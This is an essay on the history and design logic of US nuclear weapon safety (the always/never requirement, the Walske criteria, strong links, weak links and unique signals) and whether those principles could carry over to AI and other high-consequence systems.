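# Nuclear Weapon Safety Design as a Model for AI: The Always/Never Requirement, Strong Links and Weak Links

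## The always/never requirement and its numbers

The always/never requirement is that a United States nuclear weapon must always work when the President authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official handbook on nuclear matters, states it in nearly those words and applies it from a weapon's earliest design phase to its retirement. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, meets the "never" half with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), a design approach that isolates the parts needed for detonation behind barriers and accident-resistant switches. Under limits set in 1968, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Because the field ties a simple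 requirement to numerical limits, it is a candidate model for the safety engineering of artificial intelligence (AI).

The two halves of the requirement conflict. A safety switch sits in the path of the firing signal, so a switch that sticks in the blocking position makes the weapon a dud. If a weapon works 99 times in 100, adding a switch that blocks the proper signal once in 1,000 tries reduces that to about 98.9 times in 100. Duplicate parts have the opposite effect. A second firing path lets the weapon work when the first one fails, but it also gives a stray current a second way in. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), an early military study, warned that safety design carried to the extreme would reduce reliability and might leave the services with a weapon they could not use.

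The "always" requirement is looser than the "never" requirement. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former head of the laboratory's weapon safety work, records that the first designers aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses because the country had fissile material for only a few bombs. When material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one dud in 100, a larger relaxation than anyone has proposed for "never".

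### From capsules to sealed weapons

Until the mid-1950s, crews kept US nuclear weapons safe by storing the fissile core, or capsule, apart from the rest of the bomb. They usually inserted it in the aircraft's bomb bay during flight. With the capsule out, a crash could set off the conventional high explosive but could not produce a nuclear yield. Stevens calls this control absolute rather than probabilistic, except against deliberate unauthorised action. The protection mattered because accidents happened. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts five accidents in 1950 alone and more than 30 further accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960.

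Designers then moved to the sealed pit, in which the factory builds the fissile material into the weapon, inside its shell of high explosive. According to Stevens, this design was mainly attractive because it used the material more efficiently. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, adds that workers received less radiation, that crews no longer had to do delicate assembly in mid-air, and that the weapon could be carried on a missile, where nobody can insert a capsule.

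From then on an accident could involve a complete weapon, and electrical switches had to provide the protection that distance had provided before. Weaver describes how easily these safeguards could fail. The typical "ready/safe" switch was turned by a small motor that ran when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. In theory that happened only when the crew chose to arm the bomb, but in a crash a loose wire could deliver the same voltage, and on an ordinary flight a crew member could bump the control or play with it out of boredom. Other devices armed the weapon only after they sensed the right acceleration or air pressure, but they could not distinguish a bomb that had fallen out of a damaged aircraft from one the crew had dropped on purpose.

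### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up in flight. Three of its eight crew died, and two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. According to Sandia's reports from the following month (National Security Archive, 2022), one bomb's parachute never opened, and the bomb broke apart on impact with its arming sequence incomplete. Forces in the break-up pulled the lanyards that linked the other bomb to the cockpit. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming steps until it reached an arm/safe switch set to "safe". It landed almost intact.

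Parker Jones, by then the supervisor of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department (Vermont Public, *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, 2013), returned to the case in a 1969 memo. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One has no effect in the air and the break-up disabled two more, according to the extracts in The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). That left what Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. He also saw that this could happen again. A B-52 that disintegrates in the air, he wrote, is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", so the accident resembles the opening steps of an attack.

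The switch worked at Goldsboro, but Jones was troubled that the outcome depended on it alone when such switches had a poor record. Weaver notes that Jones cited several flights on which shorted wires or human error had left one in the enabled position. Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to this kind of accident. The kit was in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed it.

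On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy runway during an exercise at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and burned. Parts of the weapons burned too, though the contamination stayed close to the wreck. The weapons had gone through extreme cold and then intense heat, a sequence their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang concludes that a designer could not make a weapon safe by working through a list of expected conditions. Few people drew that lesson at the time. Stevens, who was at Sandia, recalls that its weapon developers were not particularly concerned about how their hardware behaved in accidents.

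Two crashes abroad drew public attention to nuclear weapon accidents. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven crew members. The bomber carried four weapons, and the high explosive in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering radioactive material. Searchers took until April to recover another from the sea. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home for storage. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland with four weapons, and fire and exploding charges destroyed them all. The next day the Air Force ended its airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

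Fifteen weapons went through these four accidents, and none produced a nuclear detonation. Fifteen weapons are far too few to measure a risk small enough for anyone to knowingly tolerate, and they don't establish how small that risk would have to be.

### The search for an acceptable probability

In 1955, the Army tried to estimate how often the country could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. Its Office of Special Weapons Development took the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years, used the deaths and damage from each to work out the size of an equivalent nuclear explosion, and plotted how often each size occurred. The office reasoned that since the nation had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. No public copy of the study seems to exist (a Federation of American Scientists post asks readers for one), but the Armed Forces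 Special Weapons Project reproduced its results in 1957 and built on them.

Writers often call that second document a Sandia report. The military wrote it, at Sandia Base in Albuquerque, and used the Sandia Corporation's estimates of component failure as one input. Its authors doubted the comparison at the heart of the Army's method. People treat a flood or an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, they observed, whereas after a nuclear accident they would blame the military and the scientists. They kept the Army's rates all the same, as the only logical basis they could find, and turned them into a limit for the single weapon:

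P = A × L / N

Here A is the acceptable number of accidents a year for all weapons of a given yield, L is the number of years a weapon spends in the stockpile, and N is the number of such weapons. The Army's peacetime rate for yields of 1 to 10 megatons was 5 in 100,000 a year. With a ten-year life and a hypothetical stockpile of 1,000 weapons, the same tolerance for risk can be stated as 1 in 20,000 a year for all the weapons together or 1 in 2,000,000 per weapon per lifetime.

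Few documents of the period made clear what they were counting, so the figures that circulated up to 1968 look contradictory until the missing units are added. The 1957 survey of requirements for new weapons found that the limits varied without explanation and that the conditions to which they applied were defined inconsistently. The requirements also often left out human error, which the survey guessed was ten times as likely a cause of accidents as component failure.

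| Source of the limit | Probability | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 Army study, above 10 megatons, peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | all such weapons, one year |
| 1955 Army study, 1 to 10 kilotons, peacetime | 1 in 125 | all such weapons, one year |
| Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, in storage, above 1 kiloton | 1 in 10 million | one weapon, stockpile life |
| Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, ready for use, above 10 kilotons | 1 in 50,000 | one weapon, stockpile life |
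| Typical requirement in the 1960s | 1 in 1 million | not stated |

The same gap has confused later readers. Weaver, following a popular history, says the 1957 study gives a chance of one in ten million for a stored weapon over its lifetime and one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb on an aircraft. The study does give a chance of about one in five, but for all the ready weapons between 10 and 100 kilotons combined. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, assumed that the peacetime limits allow as many expected deaths as natural disasters cause, about 500 a year. He calculated that a single large bomb would then have to kill 50 million Americans, and suspected sloppy work. However, the 1957 text sets the peacetime limits at roughly a tenth of the disaster rate, which lowers the implied toll to about 5 million.

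### The Walske criteria

By 1967 the ambiguity had become a political problem. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for developing the weapons. A standard requirement then limited the probability of accidental detonation to one in a million, but it didn't specify whether that was per weapon, per accident, or per some other unit. Walske pointed out that if it meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons carried a national risk of one in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers told him that they had meant one in a million per accident.

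Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 wrote that meaning down. The Walske criteria limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation due to malfunctions of the weapon's own components, in the absence of any input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control. Before launch, for a missile warhead, or before the pre-arm signal, for a bomb, the probability must not exceed:

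- 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime, in normal environments;
- 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per weapon exposure or accident, in abnormal environments.

Later statements also define a nuclear detonation as a nuclear yield greater than the energy of four pounds of TNT. That is about one two-billionth of the yield of a Goldsboro bomb, so a weapon that "fizzles" at a tiny fraction of its full yield still breaches the limit.

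The second criterion is conditional. It takes the accident as given and asks how likely the weapon is to detonate then. Before 1968, Weaver explains, some agencies had calculated in this way while others multiplied in the probability of the accident itself, so that a weapon could look safer merely because its owners expected few crashes. The whole risk from accidents is roughly a product:

expected detonations = number of weapons exposed to accidents × probability of detonation per exposure

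Walske's limit fixes only the second factor. Designers can meet it without estimating how often bombers will crash or trucks will burn, and a policy change such as the end of airborne alert does not alter the design standard. If the fifteen weapons in the four accidents had been exactly at the limit, the combined chance would have been 15 in a million. However, the criterion does not limit total risk. An air force that crashed ten times as often would run ten times the risk, even if all its weapons complied.

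The billion-to-one limit needs no such condition, because every weapon is certain to experience normal environments. Multiplying it by 10,000 weapons gives a national risk, excluding accidents, of one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes, which Walske's circle thought was probably acceptable.

Three weeks later the Pentagon made a similar correction to the rule on one-point safety, which covers a detonation of the high explosive that starts at a single spot, as a crash or fire might cause. Stevens explains that designers had been able to meet the one-in-a-million requirement by multiplying two probabilities, such as a one in 1,000 chance that a detonation at the worst spot would produce a nuclear yield and a one in 1,000 chance that the detonation would start there. The new wording removed the second factor by requiring that the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent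 not exceed one in a million, wherever the detonation starts.

Neither of Walske's limits covers deliberate misuse of a weapon. Stevens treats that risk separately, as use control, and says that it depends on the threat and that nobody can meaningfully express it as a probability. In his letter, Walske left the laboratories to find a design that could meet the limits. He expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons.

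### Normal and abnormal environments

Both criteria refer to the stockpile-to-target sequence, a document specific to each weapon that describes the environments the weapon may meet from storage to use. A normal environment is one in which the weapon is expected to stay safe and fully reliable. The Department of Defense gives as examples a temperature between minus 180 and plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, the jolt of a missile launch, and the shock of a container dropping up to two inches. An abnormal environment is an accident condition, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or a bullet strike, in which the weapon must stay safe but need not work.

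Distinguishing normal from abnormal environments resolves much of the conflict between "always" and "never". In normal environments, the weapon must meet both requirements. In abnormal ones, only "never" applies, so designers can let an accident ruin the weapon as long as it fails safely. They can do this only because someone has specified in writing where normal conditions end.

The written sequence can include fire and cold, but as Bunker Hill showed, it can't describe every order and combination in which they might occur in a real accident. Weaver accepts that planning for every scenario is impossible and holds that the weapon must stay safe regardless. A design that meets the criteria therefore can't depend on a complete list of accidents, though its designers still start out knowing what the weapon is and what it is for.

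AI developers often know much less than weapon designers about the conditions their systems will face. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can be used for many tasks its developer did not specify. A hospital, a bank and a teenager may all use the same model in the same hour, and its developer has no equivalent of the stockpile-to-target sequence to define normal conditions. An AI agent is a model that also acts through tools, such as software, accounts or machines. The always/never requirement for such systems would be that they do the work their users legitimately ask of them and never cause a catastrophe. It is unclear whether the engineering that limits a weapon's chance of nuclear detonation in an accident to one in a million can guide AI safety engineering, and for which parts of an AI system.

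## How strong links, weak links and exclusion regions work

In 1968 Sandia set up a safety group to examine whether its design practices could meet the Walske criteria. According to Weaver, the group could not tell because too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics. For example, if each of the fifteen weapons in the four accidents of the 1960s had carried a one in 22 chance of detonating, the odds that none would detonate would still have been about even, although the risk would have been about 45,000 times the limit.

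Calculation could not make up for the shortage of data. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that analysts had built large tables of probabilities, computer models and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to the smaller faults that could combine to cause it). All of these relied on assumptions about how ordinary parts behave in an accident, such as that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Some assumptions had no technical basis, and a few were badly wrong. The models also dealt with one hazard at a time, whereas a single crash can crush, burn and electrify a weapon.

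No one could completely analyze even simple equipment. The safety group ran a computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, whose switches resembled those of an early weapon. The results suggested far more possible failure paths than anyone could examine.

### The burned circuit boards

Stan Spray, the engineer who led the work, had his staff burn and crush weapon parts to see what happened. After a fire, a weapon's circuit diagram was no longer a reliable guide to its wiring. The plastics that insulate wires and circuit boards char over a certain range of temperatures, and the char conducts electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that the designer had kept apart. Weaver lists other surprises: wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, boards could melt and short to new places, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch into the dangerous position.

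These results showed that one weapon, which had just entered production, was vulnerable. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the few finished units until engineers had a remedy.

The group collected its damaged hardware in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting officials. Staff later mounted burned and crushed parts on a board and took them to briefings about weapons already in service. The National Security Archive reports that, by Stevens's account, senior defence officials were furious because they saw the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

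According to Plummer and Greenwood, designers' underlying mistake was to rely on accident damage, such as charred insulation or melted solder, to make a weapon safe instead of deliberately engineering a safety device. With an engineered device, designers do not have to predict everything a weapon might do in a fire. They only have to show that a few chosen parts will work as designed, even if the rest of the weapon burns unpredictably.

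### Four principles

Within about two years the group had turned this idea into the approach now called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), which aims for what Sandia calls assured safety. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes such a design as safe in any accident, including accidents that the designers never considered. In an accident, the weapon must keep dangerous energy away from the parts needed for detonation until the weapon is permanently unable to detonate.

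ENDS pursues this aim through three principles, which Sandia calls the "three I's", and a fourth that supports them.

| Principle | Meaning | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Energy that could cause detonation stays predictably separate from the parts needed for it | The barrier around the exclusion region, with its strong links shut |
| Incompatibility | The weapon responds only to energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident | The unique signal, and firing parts that need an unusual form of energy |
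| Inoperability | A part needed for detonation predictably loses its ability to function | The weak link |
| Independence | The failure of one safety subsystem says nothing about whether another will fail | Separate subsystems that work in different ways |

Donnell uses "predictably" to mean certain to happen, based on properties that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. Wherever possible, these are basic physical and chemical properties, such as a material's melting point or electrical conductivity. A designer can know what a given metal will do at each temperature without knowing how hot a particular fire will be.

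Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, sets out four steps for applying the principles, and each step deals with a problem that the previous one leaves:

1. Make the weapon unresponsive to every form of energy except the intended one, in the intended sequence.
2. Where some part would still respond to stray energy, put a barrier around it.
3. Because the barrier also blocks the energy needed for authorised use, give it an opening that only the intended signal can unlock. This is the strong link.
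4. Because barriers and strong links can themselves fail, add a part that disables the weapon before they do. This is the weak link.

### The exclusion region and its strong links

The exclusion region is the space inside the barrier, and it holds the parts the weapon needs to detonate. The barrier is mainly meant to keep out electricity, so it forms a complete metal enclosure, or Faraday cage. It also has to stop heat or mechanical energy that could set off the firing parts.

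No barrier is perfect, so a little energy always leaks through. Incompatibility makes the leakage tolerable, because a small leak does nothing if the firing parts need a form or amount of energy that is rare outside the weapon. Wolfgang advises designers to avoid signals that match a common commercial power supply, because an accident could easily bring the weapon into contact with one.

A barrier with no opening would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, as Plummer and Greenwood note. The strong link is a part of the barrier that can open to let firing energy through. It has to be rugged enough to stay shut through shock, vibration, fire and electrical disturbance up to specified levels. If damage causes it to fail, it should fail in the shut position.

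Power alone won't open a strong link, unlike the switch that saved Goldsboro, whose motor could be run by any wire carrying 28 volts. A strong link's motor or similar drive has to move in a particular pattern, and a mechanism between the drive and the opening checks each movement, much as a combination lock does. Designers have kept these mechanisms mechanical because moving metal parts are easier to predict in an accident than electronics.

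Brewer (2018) makes a related distinction between active and passive safety in a later talk, *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*. A car's airbag is active because it protects nobody until something triggers it, while a wall is passive because it protects without being triggered. A strong link is shut when it leaves the factory and stays shut if nothing happens, so it needs no sensor to detect an accident and no power to respond to one.

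Strong links do not stop a crash from setting off the high explosive directly, as happened at Palomares and Thule. The separate rule on one-point safety covers that case.

### The unique signal

A strong link opens when it receives a pattern called the unique signal. The accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, showed why the weapon needed one, because the bomb's sensors could not distinguish the aircraft's break-up from an attack. Donnell describes the unique signal as an unambiguous indication of human intent, which was absent at Goldsboro.

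Engineers study the signals that occur in ordinary handling and in accidents, such as a steady voltage, a regular pulse or the irregular noise from a damaged wire, and design the pattern to resemble none of them. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the chance that a natural source will produce the right pattern is far below one in a million. A weapon typically has two strong links, each with its own pattern, so a signal that opened one would not open the other.

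A low chance of a match on each try is not enough if an accident can produce many tries. Suppose random electrical noise had a one in ten million chance of matching the pattern on each try, and a damaged cable produced a thousand tries a second. A match would take less than three hours on average. Most strong links therefore allow only one try. A wrong signal locks the mechanism in the safe position, and no later signal can move it towards opening or reset it. The chance of a match stays at one in ten million, however long the cable keeps sparking.

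The lock-up makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because a garbled but genuine signal would also make the weapon a dud. This is tolerable only because the equipment that sends the signal can be very reliable in normal conditions.

The weapon must not contain the unique signal either. Weaver explains that the pattern is not stored anywhere in it until the aircraft or missile crew deliberately arms the weapon. A strong link's mechanism is built to match its pattern, but nothing in the weapon should be able to generate that pattern. If a memory device inside the weapon held the pattern and could transmit it, an accident could send the correct signal just by switching on the device, perhaps with a single stray voltage. The protection would then be no better than that of the old 28-volt switch.

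Brewer suggests that designers test for stored information by imagining a change to the enabling signal and asking whether anything else in the design would have to change to keep the weapon safe. If so, the weapon may already contain part of the signal. The same test can reveal a link between two safety features, if changing one signal would force changes to both features.

### Three cases

Wolfgang shows how the parts work together with drawings of one notional warhead in three situations. Signals from the missile enter through a door in the barrier and have to pass three switches in a row. The first is an ordinary internal safety switch. The second and third are strong links, drawn as a combination lock and a padlock. Beyond them is the weak link, drawn as an ice cream bar, which must be intact and of the right size and shape for the weapon to work.

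In the first case, the warhead is in normal storage or transport. All three switches are sound, and each has at most a one in a thousand chance of letting a signal through when it should not. An accidental detonation would require all three to fail, which has at most a one in a billion chance, the Walske limit for normal environments. The weak link does not reduce this chance, because it must stay intact in normal conditions so that the weapon is ready to work.

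In the second case, a transport accident brings down a power line, which touches the warhead. Wolfgang assumes that the accident has damaged and bypassed the ordinary safety switch, which was not designed to survive one. The two strong links still work, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and together they meet the accident limit of one in a million. The ice cream bar is intact because nothing has heated it, so the weapon could still detonate if energy reached the right parts. Its safety therefore depends entirely on keeping that energy out.

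The third case adds a fire, perhaps from the vehicle's fuel. The power line still supplies electricity, but the fire is now heating the strong links. As they soften, their chance of failure rises from one in a thousand to an unknown figure, so the argument that worked for the power line alone no longer holds. The warhead is still safe if heat disables the weak link long before the strong links soften, because any electricity that gets past them then reaches a weapon that can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

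The first two cases rely on keeping energy out, and the third relies on breaking the weapon before the energy gets in. Designers can use a weak link only because the accident standard does not require the weapon to work after an accident.

### The thermal race

Engineers call the contest in the third case the "thermal race". Wolfgang compares it to putting the ice cream bar and a steel lock into the same fire and asking which melts first. The bar obviously does, whatever started the fire and however hot or long it burns. A mild fire may melt neither, a stronger one melts only the bar, and a severe one melts the bar and then the lock. None of these fires opens the lock while the weapon still works.

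A weak link must survive the hottest conditions that count as normal, or it would ruin a sound weapon on a hot day. It must also fail well below the temperature that threatens the strong links and the barrier. The designer needs to know both ends of this range, and the lower end comes from the stockpile-to-target sequence.

Even though the weak link melts at a lower temperature, the strong link can fail first if the fire heats it faster than the weak link. Plummer and Greenwood say that the two should ideally sit side by side so that they are exposed to the same fire, and acknowledge that the first generation of strong links did not always achieve this.

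Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2006), in *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems*, treat the race as a problem in probability. They study the chance that the weak link has not yet disabled the system when the strong link fails. For one strong link and one weak link, with independent failure times, this is

P(race lost) = ∫ s(t) × [1 − W(t)] dt

where s(t) is the probability density of the strong link failing at time t, and W(t) is the probability that the weak link has failed by then. The integral adds up, over every moment at which the strong link might fail, the chance that the weak link is still working.

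A hypothetical example shows how much the gap between the two links' failure times matters. Suppose that in a fire the weak link fails after 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the strong link after 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. If both times follow a normal distribution, the strong link fails first in about one in two million fires. Now suppose that a hot spot reduces the strong link's average to 15 minutes. The weak link still fails 10 minutes earlier on average, but the strong link now fails first in about one in 40 fires. A designer therefore wants the strong link to withstand much more heat than the weak link.

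If the strong link fails before the weak link, a nuclear detonation does not necessarily follow. In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, a later paper on links that weaken some time before they fail, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2022) point out that this result is undesirable but not necessarily an accident. For a detonation, the right kind of energy would still have to arrive and pass through the damaged parts. But the weapon's safety is no longer assured, because nobody can say how likely that would be.

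Fire gets the most attention because crashes often involve burning fuel, but the same reasoning applies to other hazards. Weaver mentions weak links that fail when something crushes or strikes the weapon. Each weak link protects only against the hazard that breaks it, as with the ice cream bar that stayed intact beside the power line.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The figures in Wolfgang's first two cases come from one rule. The chance that two safety subsystems, A and B, both fail is

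P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed)

If the subsystems are independent, the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely, and the last term is simply P(B). Two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand times then fail together once in a million, and three fail together once in a billion:

- 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶
- 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

In Sandia's standard arrangement, each weapon has at least three safety subsystems, usually one designed for normal environments and two that must also survive accidents. Designers count all three when they assess safety in storage, but they don't count the first when they assess accidents, so the other two must meet the limit on their own.

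Engineers multiply the failure probabilities of separate subsystems because they could not demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single device. In his 2018 talk, Brewer estimates that it takes about 700 tests without a failure to reach even 50% confidence that one subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times, and only under one particular set of conditions. This fits the arithmetic, since a device that fails exactly once in a thousand times has an even chance of passing 693 tests in a row. For a device that fails once in a million times, the number is about 693,000. Many of these tests destroy the part, and Wolfgang observes that the testing would use up far more parts than the weapons will ever need.

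Sandia cannot run even 700 tests under every relevant set of conditions. Donnell states that it is impossible to "test-in" safety, because the tests are too expensive, the facilities do not exist for all of them, and no number of tests could cover the possible accidents. Brewer says that Sandia *asserts* the figure of one in a thousand for each subsystem, based on robust design from physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. The figure of one in a million is therefore the product of two engineering judgements, and it relies on a third, that the subsystems are independent.

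The third judgement matters as much as the other two. If one in a hundred failures of the first subsystem came from something that also defeated the second, the chance of both failing would be about one in 100,000, ten times the limit, even though each subsystem still met its own target. This is called a common-cause failure. To make one less likely, designers give the two strong links different mechanisms, materials or energy sources, place them apart, make them operate at different times, and sometimes assign them to different design teams.

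The multiplication doesn't automatically apply in a fire. Once the strong links have softened, their one-in-a-thousand figures no longer hold, and Wolfgang attributes the whole one-in-a-million figure to the weak link. If both strong links depend on the same weak link, a single flaw in it could let both fail before it does. Plummer and Greenwood would prefer each strong link to have its own weak link, which would restore two independent layers, but they say designers have not always managed this because space is limited and there are few suitable weak links.

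### What the safety claim assumes

*Probability of loss of assured safety in systems*, by Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, defines strong links and weak links for "high-consequence systems", not just nuclear weapons. A strong link permits operation only under intended conditions, and a weak link fails predictably and irreversibly in an accident. But the claim that a weapon built this way meets the Walske criteria rests on five assumptions, and anyone applying the design to an AI system would need to satisfy those assumptions or find substitutes for them.

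1. The designers know which energy is dangerous. They do not need to know where it will come from, but they have to know what forms and amounts could set off the weapon, or they could not build a barrier against it or decide how much leakage to allow.

2. Materials behave in known ways. The weak link's melting temperature has to be the same in every weapon and every fire, and the factory has to build each part as designed. Checking a finished part against accident conditions often destroys it, so Sandia relies on strict control of manufacturing and on tests of sample parts throughout the weapon's life.

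3. Parts fail in a fixed order. The weak link must fail before the strong links and the barrier in every credible accident, including those that combine several hazards. Donnell says that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, either together or in the worst possible order.

4. The safety subsystems fail independently. Brewer warns analysts against taking this for granted, because accident data are too scarce to confirm it and they must argue for it from the design.

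5. The danger comes from accidents and not from a clever opponent. Lightning doesn't search for the right pattern, and a fire does not choose which part to burn first. A person can do both, so the low odds that a natural source will produce the unique signal say nothing about the odds that a saboteur will.

Use control, the separate task of preventing deliberate misuse, therefore depends instead on guards, a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, and coded locks called permissive action links.

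## The case that the principles apply outside nuclear weapons

The main argument for using Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) outside nuclear weapons is that Sandia built it for accidents that nobody could list in advance, like the one at Bunker Hill. Developers of general-purpose AI models face a similar problem because they can't list every request a model will receive.

Sandia's engineers described their work in much the same way. In a report on the unique signal, Mueller, Spray and Cooper explain that the signal was a response to "a broad range of ill-defined abnormal environments". *A thematic approach to system safety* (Ekman, Werner, Covan and D'Antonio, 1998), published in the chemical industry journal *Process Safety Progress*, then took the claim beyond weapons by presenting Sandia's method as a way to design inherently safer systems.

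*A thematic approach to system safety* claims that its approach spares designers from having to establish how severe an accident could become, and from having to analyse and test every way it could unfold. An earlier conference version of the paper calls the possible scenarios "virtually infinite". For example, if an accident involves six hazards, such as fire, crushing and lightning, and each can have any of ten severities, the hazards can occur in 720 different orders with a million combinations of severity. That makes 720 million cases, without counting other variables such as the direction of the fire.

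The list of things designers can skip includes "time races", which is surprising because the thermal race between the weak link and the strong link is a time race. The claim makes sense only if the weak link stops working before the strong link does in every fire, and Sandia's first strong links did not fully meet that condition.

Designers still have to know what an accident could release, just as a chemical engineer has to know which tank holds the chlorine. The argument for extending ENDS to AI is therefore strongest where a developer can specify the outcome to prevent, such as a valve opening or money leaving an account, and weaker where the harm could take many forms.

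Sandia also tried to apply the idea to people, who are much harder to predict than metal. *Human factors experts at Sandia take new approach to studying human failure* describes work by two of its staff, Forsythe and Wenner, that grew out of a weapon safety project. The traditional method was to list everything a person might do wrong, but Forsythe and Wenner looked for conditions that make any kind of mistake more likely, so that managers could change those conditions. This may be a closer precedent for AI than the weapon itself, because an AI model, like a person, has no physical property as predictable as a melting point. However, better working conditions only make mistakes less likely, whereas ENDS relies on physics for a predictable response.

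### The gas furnace

Covan (1998), in *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, applied isolation, incompatibility and inoperability to the control system of a gas furnace and compared the result with conventional practice. Many industries move large amounts of energy through control systems, and Covan wanted to prevent unintended releases in both ordinary operation and accidents. A simplified home furnace, which is an illustration and not Covan's own design, shows how the reasoning works:

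1. Identify the hazardous energy. Here it is the energy in the fuel gas. The danger is that gas will flow without a flame to burn it, collect in the house and then meet a spark.

2. Find what releases it. In a common type of furnace, the controller starts a fan, checks that air is moving, heats an igniter and sends 24 volts to the gas valve. A spring shuts the valve when the voltage stops. However, the valve will also open if a damaged wire brings it 24 volts from somewhere else in the furnace.

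3. Isolate the valve. A metal enclosure around its electrical drive keeps loose wires from touching it.

4. Make the valve incompatible with stray power. The drive ignores a steady voltage and opens the valve only after a particular pattern of pulses. The controller sends the pattern once it has checked the fan and the igniter.

5. Choose what fails first. A spring-loaded shut-off goes into the gas pipe, and a piece of soft alloy holds it open. The alloy melts at about 100 degrees Celsius and the valve's aluminium body at about 660, so a house fire should close the pipe permanently before it damages the valve.

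Ordinary furnace design relies more on detecting faults. A flame sensor detects whether the gas is burning, and a temperature switch cuts the power if the furnace overheats. Each device deals with a fault that someone thought of, and it has to work when that fault occurs. In the redesigned furnace, a flood, a short circuit or a mouse chewing the wires can't open the valve, because none of them produces the right pattern. The difference is one of degree, since an ordinary valve already has a passive safety feature, a spring that shuts it when the power fails.

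A furnace controller, unlike a stored weapon, must be able to produce the opening pattern, because the furnace has to light itself many times a day with nobody present. The enclosure and the pattern therefore protect against stray electricity but not against a controller that sends the right pattern at the wrong time, and the same would be true of an AI controller.

A weapon's strong link also locks after one wrong signal, which would be a serious nuisance in a house. Suppose the controller garbles one signal in 100,000 and the furnace lights 5,000 times a winter. If one garbled signal locked the valve for good, about one furnace in 20 would shut down each winter. An engineer would probably let the furnace try again, even though this would give electrical noise more chances to match the pattern.

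Even with these changes, the furnace is good evidence that the principles apply outside nuclear weapons. It has a known hazard that can escape by only one path, and a designer can protect that path without predicting how the house might burn.

### The surety programme

In the same decade, Sandia promoted a broader version of its methods under the name "surety". Its brochure *What is Surety* defines surety as a level of confidence that a system will operate exactly as planned in expected and unexpected circumstances. Surety covers reliability in normal environments, safety in abnormal ones, and security and use control in "malevolent" ones, where someone is trying to cause harm. Matalucci's *Surety applications in transportation* used the same three categories to describe threats to transport systems.

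One early project tried to turn surety into a general design process. The team planned to test it on an automated operation for handling nuclear materials. *High Consequence System Surety process description* records that "programmatic changes" ended the work early, and illustrates the process with a hypothetical example.

Sandia Technology's *Confidence by Design* (1999) made a broader claim, presenting surety as a way to design "any system", from aircraft to financial networks. Sandia divided systems into four levels, and systems whose failure would have worse consequences needed a higher level.

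| Level | What it relies on | Sandia's examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | The product usually works, and the owner repairs or replaces it if it fails | Most manufactured goods |
| II | Trained people step in to prevent or handle trouble | Commercial air travel, most military operations |
| III | Engineers build safety features into the system | Automatic cooling in reactors, older nuclear weapons |
| IV | The laws of nature and mathematics assure safety, as far as possible | Modern nuclear weapons |

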